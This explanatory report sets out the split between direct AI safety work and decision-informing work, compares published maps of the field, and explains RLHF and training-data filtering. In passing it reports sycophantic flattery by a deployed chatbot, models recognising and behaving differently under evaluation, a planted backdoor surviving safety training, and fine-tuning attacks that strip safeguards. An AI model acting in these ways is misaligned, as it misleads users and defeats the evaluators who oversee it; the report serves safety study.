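# Research to make AI systems safe and research to help people decide about AI

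## What is the difference between making an AI system safe and helping people decide about it?

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce the harm that AI systems cause. In this report, *direct safety work* means research whose success would make an AI system itself less likely to cause harm. Researchers do this by changing how a model behaves or by adding safeguards that keep bad outputs from reaching anyone. *Decision-informing work* means research whose success would help people decide better about building, releasing, restricting or withdrawing AI systems. This work leaves the systems themselves unchanged. The literature has several names for the two kinds of research, and no single text seems to have coined the distinction.

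In a hypothetical case, a company's staff notice that a chatbot nearly ready for release sometimes encourages users to stop taking their medicine. One team retrains the model to stop this. A second team, without changing the model, runs many thousands of simulated conversations, finds the behaviour in 4 of every 1,000, and reports this to the executive who approves releases. Both teams are working on the same flaw, probably with similar test conversations. But the first team succeeds if the model changes, while the second succeeds if the executive makes a better choice, which might be to delay the launch, sell only to customers with no use for health advice, or go ahead knowing the risk.

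The two teams can reduce different factors in a rough estimate of expected harm, *N* × *r* × *s*, where *N* is the number of conversations the release allows, *r* is the rate of the bad behaviour and *s* is the average damage each time it occurs. Suppose the planned launch means 10 million conversations a month and the model behaves badly in 4 per 1,000, or 40,000 a month. If retraining lowers *r* to 1 per 1,000, the same launch produces 10,000 bad conversations. The measuring team does not change *r*, but if the executive reads its report and cuts the launch to a tenth of the planned size, the unimproved model produces 4,000. If she would have launched at full size regardless of the report, the number stays at 40,000 and the measurement does not reduce harm that month. Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for how much the expected outcome improves when a decision can depend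 on a piece of evidence.

Something similar happened in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had missed the problem before launch and began to withdraw the update on April 28. Its notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and listed remedies of both kinds. The company said it would refine its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model, which is direct safety work. It also promised more evaluations and more chances for users to test a model before deployment, which would mostly help whoever approves the next update.

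### How developers train, test and release a language model

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text. In *pre-training*, they run the program on this text, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers (its *weights*) wherever its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. When the rewards come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers typically alternate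 between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful text, to make an AI *system*. *Deployment* means putting that system into use, either externally, for customers or the public, or internally, for the company's own staff. It can happen repeatedly, because the company has to decide again whether to release the system each time it makes an update. Willison (2025) noted that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

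*Alignment* is making an AI system pursue the goals and show the behaviour its designers intend. Some definitions are broader, and in the glossary by Bengio and colleagues the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The retraining team in the example is doing alignment work. Direct safety work is a wider category. For example, a filter that catches the medicine advice after the model has written it makes the system safer without changing the model's alignment. Alignment by training also needs someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models become more capable than their supervisors. *Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In one proposed method, debate, a model defends its answer against a second system and a person picks the winner.

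An *evaluation* tests what an AI system can do, such as whether the chatbot could explain how to make a poison, or what it tends to do, such as how often it discourages people from taking their medicine. *Red teaming* means deliberately searching for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system, unlike a fixed set of questions, but Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problem does not show the risk to be low. *Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations, rather than its behaviour, in terms people can understand. One motive for it is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. The measuring team's figure of 4 per 1,000 therefore applies to simulated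 conversations, and the rate among real users could be higher.

Results like these reach decision-makers in a few standard forms. The company may have set a *risk threshold*, a level of capability or risk at which it must take a specified action. For example, it might rule out a launch above 2 per 1,000. It may ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It may also publish a *risk report*, its own assessment of the risk from its systems.

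### Two questions for sorting research

Projects can be sorted by asking whether success would reduce harm even if nobody's decision changed, and whether it would reduce harm even if the AI system stayed the same. This is a working test, not an established one from the literature.

A "decision" here means a choice about whether, when and on what terms to build or use a system. Most of these are *deployment decisions*, which are choices to release, limit, delay or withdraw an AI system, including its use inside the company that built it. Choosing to ship the retrained model in place of the old one doesn't count, because someone always has to make that choice, and if it counted, nothing would pass the first question. The first question therefore holds the launch, its date and its customers fixed, while the second holds the model and its filters fixed.

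| | Harm would fall with the system unchanged | Harm would not fall with the system unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm would fall with no decision changed** | Both: a tool that detects deception inside a model, for use in training and as grounds for a warning | First only: retraining the chatbot to stop discouraging medicine |
| **Harm would not fall with no decision changed** | Second only: measuring how often it does so and reporting to the executive | Neither: making the chatbot write computer code faster |

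"First only" is direct safety work, and "second only" is decision-informing work. The example under "both" follows Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which expressed the hope that reliably detecting bad behaviour through interpretability would help researchers find training methods that avoid it and, in the meantime, let them warn others against deploying the model.

Work can also get two yeses without improving an AI system or informing anyone's choice about one. Suppose researchers develop better offline backups, and a hospital uses them to recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack. Harm falls if the deployment decisions are held fixed, and it also falls if the AI system is held fixed. In the arithmetic above, the backups lower *s*. Bengio and colleagues call these defensive technologies and treat them as part of *societal resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb and recover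 from harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise gives resilience its own area, apart from system development and from the risk assessment that informs decisions. Holding the decisions and the system fixed at the same time distinguishes the backups from the deception detector, because only the backups still reduce harm.

The "neither" cell also includes a case that doesn't fit well. A fix for the chatbot might take six months to apply, so that it helps only if the executive postpones the launch. It fails both questions because it needs both a new decision and a new system. But it is plainly safety work, and is most sensibly read as direct safety work that depends on a decision.

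### Aim, use and effect

The test sorts projects by aim, regardless of method. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends defining the whole field this way, so that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper argues against defining the field by the methods of safety engineering, since that would exclude theoretical work and governance proposals with the same purpose. It also allows one project to serve several purposes. The argument also applies to the division within the field, since the two teams in the example could run identical conversations through identical software and differ only in what they want the results for.

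People may use research for something other than its intended purpose, or not use it at all. The measuring team's conversations might become training data for the next version, so that a project meant to inform a decision ends up changing the model. Or the executive might never read the report. Research can also have unintended effects. Retraining might teach the chatbot to behave well only in conversations that look like tests. The measured rate would then drop without any drop in the real rate, and the executive would approve a launch she would otherwise have stopped.

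Some research aims neither to make AI systems safe nor to help people decide about them. One example, taken up in a discussion titled *defining alignment research* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, is research to understand how neural networks work. People in the field tend to hypothesise that this understanding will help alignment more than it helps capabilities, but for many interpretability researchers that hope is not part of the goal. This limits how well research can be sorted by aim. It is also easy to state an aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Asking what the research would do if it succeeded gives some protection against this, though people can still disagree about what counts as success.

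### Who decides, and what they decide

Developers make the earliest choices and most of the later ones. They decide whether to start a training run, whether staff may use the new model inside the company, whether to release it, to whom and with what restrictions, and whether to withdraw it. Governments can forbid a use, set conditions on release or demand information, and they also choose systems for their own departments. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about model releases. Business customers decide whether to build on a model and for which tasks. The firm that puts the medicine chatbot on a pharmacy's website, for example, makes that decision separately from the developer. Investors choose which developers to fund and on what conditions. Members of the public decide whether to use a system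 and what to tell it, and as voters they have some influence over the rules.

These people need different evidence, and at different times. A company that runs its model as an online service can start pulling a bad update within days, as OpenAI did. A company cannot recall a model whose weights it has published for anyone to download, so nearly all the useful evidence about an *open-weight* model has to be available before release. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies deploy only internally. In practice, this leaves decisions about those systems to the developer alone.

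Researchers employed by governments may be working to make AI systems safer or to help people decide about them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, partly to get evidence of their own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the institutes' research as mainly empirical and meant for governments, companies and others to act on. But it also includes research on how to make advanced systems safer in their remit, and it quotes plans for model-level technical safeguards.

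### Two distinctions that look similar

Direct safety work and decision-informing work can each be technical or non-technical. The measuring team's work informs decisions, and it is technical from start to finish. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) describes a whole field of such work, consisting of technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this field from AI safety and alignment because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". One example is research on whether watermarks (hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-made) work well enough for the policies that rely on them. Direct safety work, in turn, can include writing a behaviour specification, a document many developers use to set out how a model should act in various situations and to guide its training. A lawyer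 or philosopher who improves that document is doing direct safety work without writing any code.

Direct safety work and decision-informing work both count as safety research, as distinct from capabilities research, which Anthropic defines as work aimed at making AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Both can be confused with capabilities research. Decision-informing researchers often study capabilities, for instance by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they do not try to increase them. Direct safety work can also make a product better, and RLHF is the standard example. Anthropic reports that safety researchers have often debated whether RLHF, which also generates economic value, "really" was safety research, and answers that it was. The company argues that later safety techniques built on RLHF, and that proof that alignment makes models more valuable may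 lead developers to invest more in alignment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells models that it trains with such methods.

RLHF counts as direct safety work under the two-question test wherever developers use it to make a model less likely to do harm, regardless of the revenue it brings in. It is harder to tell whether RLHF lowered risk overall, because a company can also sell a better-behaved model sooner and to more people. In the invented release, that means a smaller *r* and a larger *N*.

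## How do published maps of the field draw the line?

Since 2020, at least five groups of authors have published schemes that separate making an AI system safe from finding out how safe it is. They named the categories differently and divided the field for different reasons, and three of the five used more than two categories.

### Five schemes, from 2020 to 2026

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined 29 directions of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, without ranking them. They start from delegation, in which a person hands a task to an AI system, and name three human abilities it depends on. *Comprehension* is understanding how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to the system what it should do, whether through code, recorded data or typed requests. *Control*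 is keeping or regaining command of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. They classified human abilities so that their arguments would not depend on treating AI systems as agents, and to keep attention on the people responsible for those systems.

For the chatbot that discourages people from taking their medicine, comprehension means knowing how often it does so, instruction includes retraining it, and control includes taking it offline. Comprehension comes closest to the aim of decision-informing work, since Critch and Krueger value it for letting people reason about how a system will respond before they deploy it. Instruction comes closest to direct safety work. Control is harder to assign because it involves both changing the system, by building a reliable off-switch, and deciding whether to press it. Critch and Krueger concede that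 the boundary between instruction and control is a little arbitrary, since pulling the plug could be called an "instruction" that the laws of physics carry out. They keep control separate because it overrides every other instruction.

Their account of how a catastrophe might happen also shows where better information would help. If a single team builds a system that humanity can neither stop nor survive, the team may not have recognised that the system was unstoppable, or that it was misaligned. Or it may have known both, and either the system was deployed without its permission or the team deployed it deliberately. Better comprehension might help a team recognise the danger, but it would not stop a team that already knew and chose to deploy the system.

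Anthropic published a simpler division in March 2023, in a statement of its views on AI safety. Its two goals were to develop better techniques for making AI systems safer and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe they are. The company wanted a research portfolio that would be useful whether safety turned out to be easy, hard or impossible. Two of its three categories of research roughly follow the two goals (the third is capabilities research). *Alignment capabilities* means new algorithms for training systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. *Alignment science* means evaluating and understanding whether systems are really aligned, how well the training techniques work, and how far their success will extend to more capable models. Anthropic compared the two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that exposes their limits, and it placed some of its work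 on honesty on the border between them.

Alignment science differs somewhat from decision-informing work because its results can be used in two ways. Researchers can use a flaw they find in a training method to improve the method and produce a better model. They can also use a series of such flaws to argue that development should stop, and Anthropic wrote that alignment science would be desperately needed for that purpose if alignment proved nearly impossible. Only the second use informs a choice about whether to build or release a system, though work toward the first can also produce evidence for that choice. According to Anthropic, if safety is insoluble, the failure of its own safety techniques would be a key sign of it.

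Later that year, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned the division into a cycle in *AI Alignment*. They wanted a survey that beginners could follow, with categories that matched what researchers do at particular stages of a system's life. The cycle starts with *alignment requirements*, which state concretely what properties a system should have, in which settings, and how to measure them. *Forward alignment* trains a system to meet the requirements. It covers learning from feedback and learning to stay aligned when real inputs differ from the training data. *Backward alignment* then checks whether the trained system is aligned in practice (assurance) and sets rules for developing and using it (governance). It also revises the requirements for the next round of training. If tests showed that the chatbot gave worse medical advice in Spanish, for instance, the developers might add Spanish conversations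 to the requirements.

The word "backward" is a bit misleading, since Ji and colleagues expect this work to happen before, during and after training. They also put two different uses of evidence under one heading. Assurance is supposed to give people confidence in a system before they deploy it, so it counts as work that informs decisions. But the revised requirements feed into training, so some backward alignment reduces harm by changing the model. Ji and colleagues place governance alongside both uses, arguing that assurance alone cannot account for the complexity of the real world.

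Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, separates gathering evidence from acting on it. He was concerned with loss of control over very capable AI, and asked what makes a civilisation competent to avoid it. His answer has three parts:

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
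- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith's toy model puts all AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. If *F* is the frontier and *S* is the top of the safety range, the developer is safe as long as *F* ≤ *S*. Suppose that *F* is 6, *S* is 8 and the next planned model would be a 9. Safety progress might raise *S* to 10, which would make the plan safe. Restraint would keep *F* at 8 or below. Risk evaluation moves neither number, but a developer who wrongly believes that *S* is already 10 will see no reason for restraint. (The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith stresses that real capability has many dimensions.)

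He also offers an analogy of an expedition entering a cave partly covered in toxic slime. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stay put until the way is clear. The three factors describe what a civilisation can do, so they include much besides research. Restraint, for example, covers limits on money and computing power, agreements between developers, government enforcement, and protests and boycotts. After a series that dealt mostly with safety progress, Carlsmith discusses restraint in more detail in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wrote it while working at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

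The fifth scheme came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities on which a wide range of scientists could agree, and it excludes AI policy research. It divides the priorities into three areas. *Risk assessment* tries to determine how severe and how likely a potential harm is, and whether it crosses a threshold that demands action. *Development* covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying that it complies. *Control* covers monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. This scheme links evidence to decisions more explicitly than the other four, because Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues state that consequential development and deployment decisions depend on risk assessments.

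A year later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) revised the scheme by making societal resilience a fourth area. In 2025 it had been a short subsection of control. They argued that the growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents showed that trying to prevent harm was not enough.

### Where six kinds of work fall

The table compares how the schemes classify six kinds of work. "Fits" means the placement is inferred from the authors' definitions, and "not placed" means the authors did not put the item in any of their categories.

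| | Critch and Krueger | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues | Carlsmith | Tegmark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training from human feedback** | Instruction, as preference learning | Alignment capabilities | Forward alignment | Fits safety progress | Development |
| **Interpretability** | Comprehension, as transparency | Alignment science | Backward alignment, with a note that it can help training | Not placed; a possible milestone | Development, under verification |
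| **Dangerous-capability tests** | Fits comprehension | Fits alignment science | Backward alignment | Risk evaluation | Risk assessment |
| **Red teaming** | Fits comprehension | Both categories | Backward alignment, with a note that it is also part of training | Not placed; fits risk evaluation | Development, in two places |
| **Monitoring in use** | Fits comprehension or control | Not placed | Backward alignment | Not placed; fits risk evaluation or safety progress | Control |
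| **Limits on development** | Fits none of the three | Not placed; a conclusion that evidence might support | Backward alignment, under governance | Capability restraint | Policy excluded; hardware to enforce limits is under control |

Training from human feedback and dangerous-capability tests never share a category in the table, but the 2026 revision has an exception. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend testing what an openly released model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm, and they refer the reader to the development area, where they discuss the safety of open-weight models. Such a test is effectively a dangerous-capability test, and its results bear directly on whether to publish the weights.

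### Why the placements differ

Anthropic lists red teaming twice because researchers can use a successful attack in two ways. In automated red teaming, software generates inputs that are likely to cause trouble, records the model's responses, and then trains the model to respond better. A researcher could also report the same attack as evidence that an existing training method doesn't work. In a footnote to their discussion of assurance, Ji and colleagues similarly call red teaming a key component of adversarial training, which means training on inputs designed to make a model fail. In the Singapore scheme, red teams attack the specification as well as the finished system. Red teaming is a method, so readers can't tell from the name alone which aim a project serves.

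Interpretability has this problem too, and a second one because the word can also refer to a property of a system. Ji and colleagues list interpretability as one of four objectives for aligned systems, alongside robustness, controllability and ethicality, but also list interpretability techniques as a form of assurance. Building a model whose reasoning people can follow changes the model, while inspecting a finished model leaves it unchanged. Carlsmith avoids classifying interpretability and mentions a large advance in it only as one of several intermediate milestones that a strategy could aim for.

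The Singapore scheme puts all of verification under development, even though Tegmark and colleagues write that verification techniques can play a central role in safety cases. Verification produces evidence that a system meets its specification, and they include robustness tests, mathematical proofs and interpretability in it. They class it as development because they borrowed a sequence from safety engineering, in which engineers specify, build and then verify, and a product is unfinished until someone has checked it.

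A reasonable argument for this placement is that verification and risk assessment check different things. A system can meet its specification and still do harm if the specification left something out. For example, the medicine chatbot might pass every test of a rule against telling people to stop their treatment, yet encourage them to double the dose. Risk assessment is supposed to catch that. But the executive who approves the launch would want to see both results, and either a failed verification or a bad risk assessment might stop the launch. By the two-question test, verification is direct safety work when engineers use the results to repair the system, and decision-informing work when the results go to the executive. The Singapore Consensus sorts verification by its stage in the engineering process, which leaves out this difference.

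In a footnote on safety cases, Carlsmith describes a more basic overlap. He says that risk evaluation "overlaps notably with safety progress", because making systems safe and understanding when they are safe are closely tied. His toy model helps explain why. The safety range is what a developer *can* do safely, which depends partly on what the developer can detect. A company that cannot tell which of two training methods produces a deceptive model cannot reliably build a safe system with either. A good enough test would let it choose the right method, so *S* can rise because of better measurement, even if nobody has invented a new training technique. In this case, though, better evidence would reduce harm by changing which model the company builds, rather than by changing a decision about deployment.

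The schemes also differ over where the AI system ends. Tegmark and colleagues say that development and control overlap because people count different things as part of the system. Their example is an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Work on the filter is development if the filter counts as part of the system, and control if only the language model does. The disagreement matters little here, because work on the filter is direct safety work either way. Monitoring is harder to classify, because a monitor that blocks a harmful answer is a safeguard but can also keep records that later lead a company to withdraw the product.

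Some monitoring has little to do with safeguards. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues described *ecosystem monitoring*, which includes tracing how people use AI systems, identifying where models came from and tracking specialised chips. They classified it as control, but much of it informs decisions, since they hoped it would enable better-informed governance. In the 2026 edition Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues moved it to societal resilience, alongside incident response, and also gave the control area a subsection on "controlling and evaluating" highly capable systems. As a result, research that informs decisions now appears in at least three of the four areas, if one includes the open-weight tests in the development area.

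Published maps differ on where resilience belongs. Carlsmith counts "hardening" the world against rogue AI as safety progress, because a developer can safely build more powerful systems in a world that can better withstand them. The Singapore Consensus first treated resilience as a form of control and then as a separate area.

The maps differ most on limits to AI development, mostly because they were written for different purposes. Carlsmith wanted to know what would keep a civilisation safe, so he had to include the ability to stop. Anthropic was describing its research as a company that builds AI systems, and it mentions halting development only as something that research might one day justify. The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy to concentrate on technical questions, but it includes hardware that could block unauthorised computing jobs. It also proposes building systems with less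 autonomy, generality or intelligence, which limits what developers build through the design of the system. Critch and Krueger note that people could agree never to build AI that humanity cannot stop, but they set this possibility aside because they are asking how safely such a system could be deployed if someone did build it. Its absence from their three abilities is therefore little evidence of how important they thought it was.

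### Maps that sort by something else

Other overviews of the field group research in ways that mix the two kinds. Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) groups it by the strategy behind it. Some researchers start from a *threat model*, a specific story about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and try to prevent it. Others pursue plans for building safe general-purpose AI, do work that should help under many different stories, try to clear up confusion about basic concepts, or build up the field itself. Under this arrangement, a test for deceptive behaviour and a training method that prevents it could belong together, since both address the same threat. This helps a newcomer choose a problem to work on, but is less useful for working out who needs the results.

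The yearly "shallow reviews" of technical AI safety, which began in 2023, are catalogues of active research agendas. The first edition grouped evaluations and interpretability as ways of understanding existing models and listed attempts to control models separately, which is fairly close to the line between evidence and intervention. The 2025 edition gave evaluations their own heading, alongside others such as "white-box" safety, which relies on access to a model's internals, and "black-box" safety, which does not. Dividing research by access helps researchers work out what equipment they need, but it groups teams that inspect a model's internals to edit them with teams that inspect them to advise against release.

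Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the Alignment Forum discussion *defining alignment research*. He argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that it is hard to predict which of them a given piece of research will affect. Sorting individual projects into alignment and capabilities therefore doesn't work well. He proposed judging research instead by how much it focuses on worst-case misbehaviour and how much it tries to understand AI systems scientifically rather than just engineer better ones.

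Part of Ngo's argument also applies to the distinction between direct safety work and decision-informing work, though he was not writing about it. Nobody who starts a project on a model's internal computations can be sure whether it will lead to a new training method, a warning, both or neither. The two-question test sorts projects by aim, which avoids this problem for a project with a narrow purpose, such as measuring whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not for open-ended research into how models think. The five schemes partly avoid the problem by sorting broad areas of work, but the red-teaming and interpretability rows of the table suggest that areas can have it too.

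### What survives across the schemes

All five schemes separate changing what an AI system does from learning about it. This is some evidence that the distinction is useful, but it would be stronger if the schemes had been developed independently. Ji and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger, for example, and Tegmark and colleagues drew on earlier research agendas, including one from Anthropic. The schemes are also most alike at the extremes. None classifies training from human feedback as mainly a way to gather evidence, and the only dangerous-capability test clearly placed on the development side is the one for open-weight models.

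There is less agreement about whom the evidence is for. It might be for the person delegating a task, the researchers who will train the next version, the executive who approves a launch, or a government considering a halt. Comprehension, alignment science and backward alignment all include evidence that matters only because someone uses it to improve a model, so decision-informing work is a narrower category than any of them. Risk evaluation and risk assessment come closer, but they are also meant to guide the choice of safer methods. A reader who treated these terms as synonyms for decision-informing work would include a good deal of direct safety work.

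The field does not fit into exactly two categories. Control, governance, capability restraint and societal resilience each include activities that neither change a system nor provide evidence about it, such as enforcing an agreement or recovering from an attack. Carlsmith's map is the most helpful here because it treats the ability to act on evidence as a separate factor that can be strong or weak. A developer could accurately estimate its safety range and still exceed it, perhaps because it expects a competitor to do so first.

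## How is research on building safe systems supposed to reduce risk?

Developers can reward better behaviour after pre-training, remove dangerous material from a model's training text, or design a system with a provable limit on the harm it does. In the estimate *N* × *r* × *s*, rewarding better behaviour and proving limits are both meant to lower *r*, the rate of bad behaviour. Removing dangerous material mostly lowers *s*, the average damage, because a model trained on little text about pathogens is less useful to an attacker even when it complies with his requests.

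### Training from human feedback

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a default part of many language-model pipelines. If people consistently reward harmless answers, training makes harmless answers more likely.

The developer starts by collecting comparisons. Suppose a user tells the medicine chatbot that she feels well and asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. The model produces two answers. Answer A is advice to keep taking the tablets and talk to her doctor, while answer B is congratulations and advice to trust her body. A human rater picks A.

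People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *R*(*x*, *y*). The usual method borrows an assumption from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It holds that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is the answer the rater chose and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the one she rejected, the reward model learns by minimising

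$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the difference into a probability and 𝔼 is an average over all the comparisons.

Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 38%, and the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5. The difference is now 2, the predicted chance is 88%, and the loss falls to 0.13. Real training does this over many thousands of comparisons at once, so that the reward model can also score answers nobody has rated.

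In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot itself to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is a frozen copy of it from before this step, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their probabilities for each answer differ. The penalty is needed because the reward model has only learned from answers resembling those of the starting model. Its scores for very different answers may be badly wrong, and without a penalty the training would tend to find answers that it wrongly scores highly.

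The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B were the only possible answers, the best solution would multiply each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>*R*/β</sup> and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. With the trained scores above and β = 1, B falls to 17%. With β = 0.5 it falls below 3%, and with β = 2 it only falls to 36%. A weaker penalty removes more of the bad advice, but it also makes mistakes in the ratings more harmful. If the rater had preferred B and the scores were reversed, β = 0.5 would raise B from 60% to about 99%.

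Dung and Mai point out that RLHF relies on raters recognising good answers and on the reward model representing their preferences accurately. In the example, a rater without medical training might choose B because it seems kinder. Or the reward model might learn that raters like long answers that mention doctors, and so score a long, wrong answer that mentions them above a short, correct one. Scalable oversight methods such as debate are meant to help raters recognise good answers.

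### Replacing some of the raters with written principles

Human comparisons are also slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI evaluator makes some of the comparisons by applying a list of principles written by people, often called a constitution. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. An evaluator model then used a principle to pick the better answer from each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices, much as they would with human choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness, so AI comparisons replaced human ones only for harmlessness.

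For the tablets question, a principle might be to prefer the answer that is less likely to lead someone to endanger their health. Developers can apply it to a million pairs of answers for little more than the cost of computing, and can change it without hiring new raters. Dung and Mai report that the method has worked even when the evaluator and the model in training came from the same starting model. But such an evaluator may share the chatbot's errors about medicine.

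When either kind of feedback appears to work, the executive who approves the chatbot's launch knows only that it behaves well on prompts like those in training. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a *backdoor*, meaning that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good answers and adversarial training could together fail to remove the backdoor. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers. But it shows that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on others, even after several kinds of safety training. The executive would also want to know how often the raters had approved bad medical advice, because a reward model trained on their mistakes would give that advice a high score too.

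### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Training from feedback mostly changes how a model responds, and much of what it learned in pre-training stays in its weights. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because anyone can *fine-tune* them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that attackers can consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They instead tried to stop the model from learning dangerous material at all.

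The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights), on about 550 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on filtered versions. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on risky biology. In the main phase of pre-training, the researchers discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, one version of the filter used a second model to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share discarded to about 5% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

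To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions correctly from the choices alone, so the researchers dropped those as too easy to guess and kept the other 868. The table compares the unfiltered model with the version that used the second check.

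| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons-related biology** (guessing scores 25%) | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| **General knowledge** (MMLU) | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| **Physical common sense** (PIQA) | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| **Predicting the last word of a passage** (LAMBADA) | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| **Continuing everyday descriptions** (HellaSwag) | 55.2% | 55.8% |

The unfiltered model scored about 19 points above guessing on the biology questions and the filtered one about 9 points above, so filtering removed roughly half of the measured knowledge. In a harder format, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering lowered the general knowledge score by about one point and slightly raised scores on the other three tests. These were weak models, though, and filtering might do more harm to a capable model's other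 abilities.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier protections. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about 50 US dollars in computing. The attacker would also need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is the real obstacle, since creating the original question sets and accompanying documents cost more than 200,000 dollars.

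An attacker can also get round a filter without fine-tuning. The filtered models could answer the biology questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so an attacker might connect one to a search engine. *Circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made it much harder to get answers this way. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt defeated all of the protections.

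Filtering also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were more vulnerable to some attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. If so, filtering would not help much with the medicine chatbot, because telling someone to trust her body and stop her tablets takes no rare knowledge.

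### Does filtering work better in larger models?

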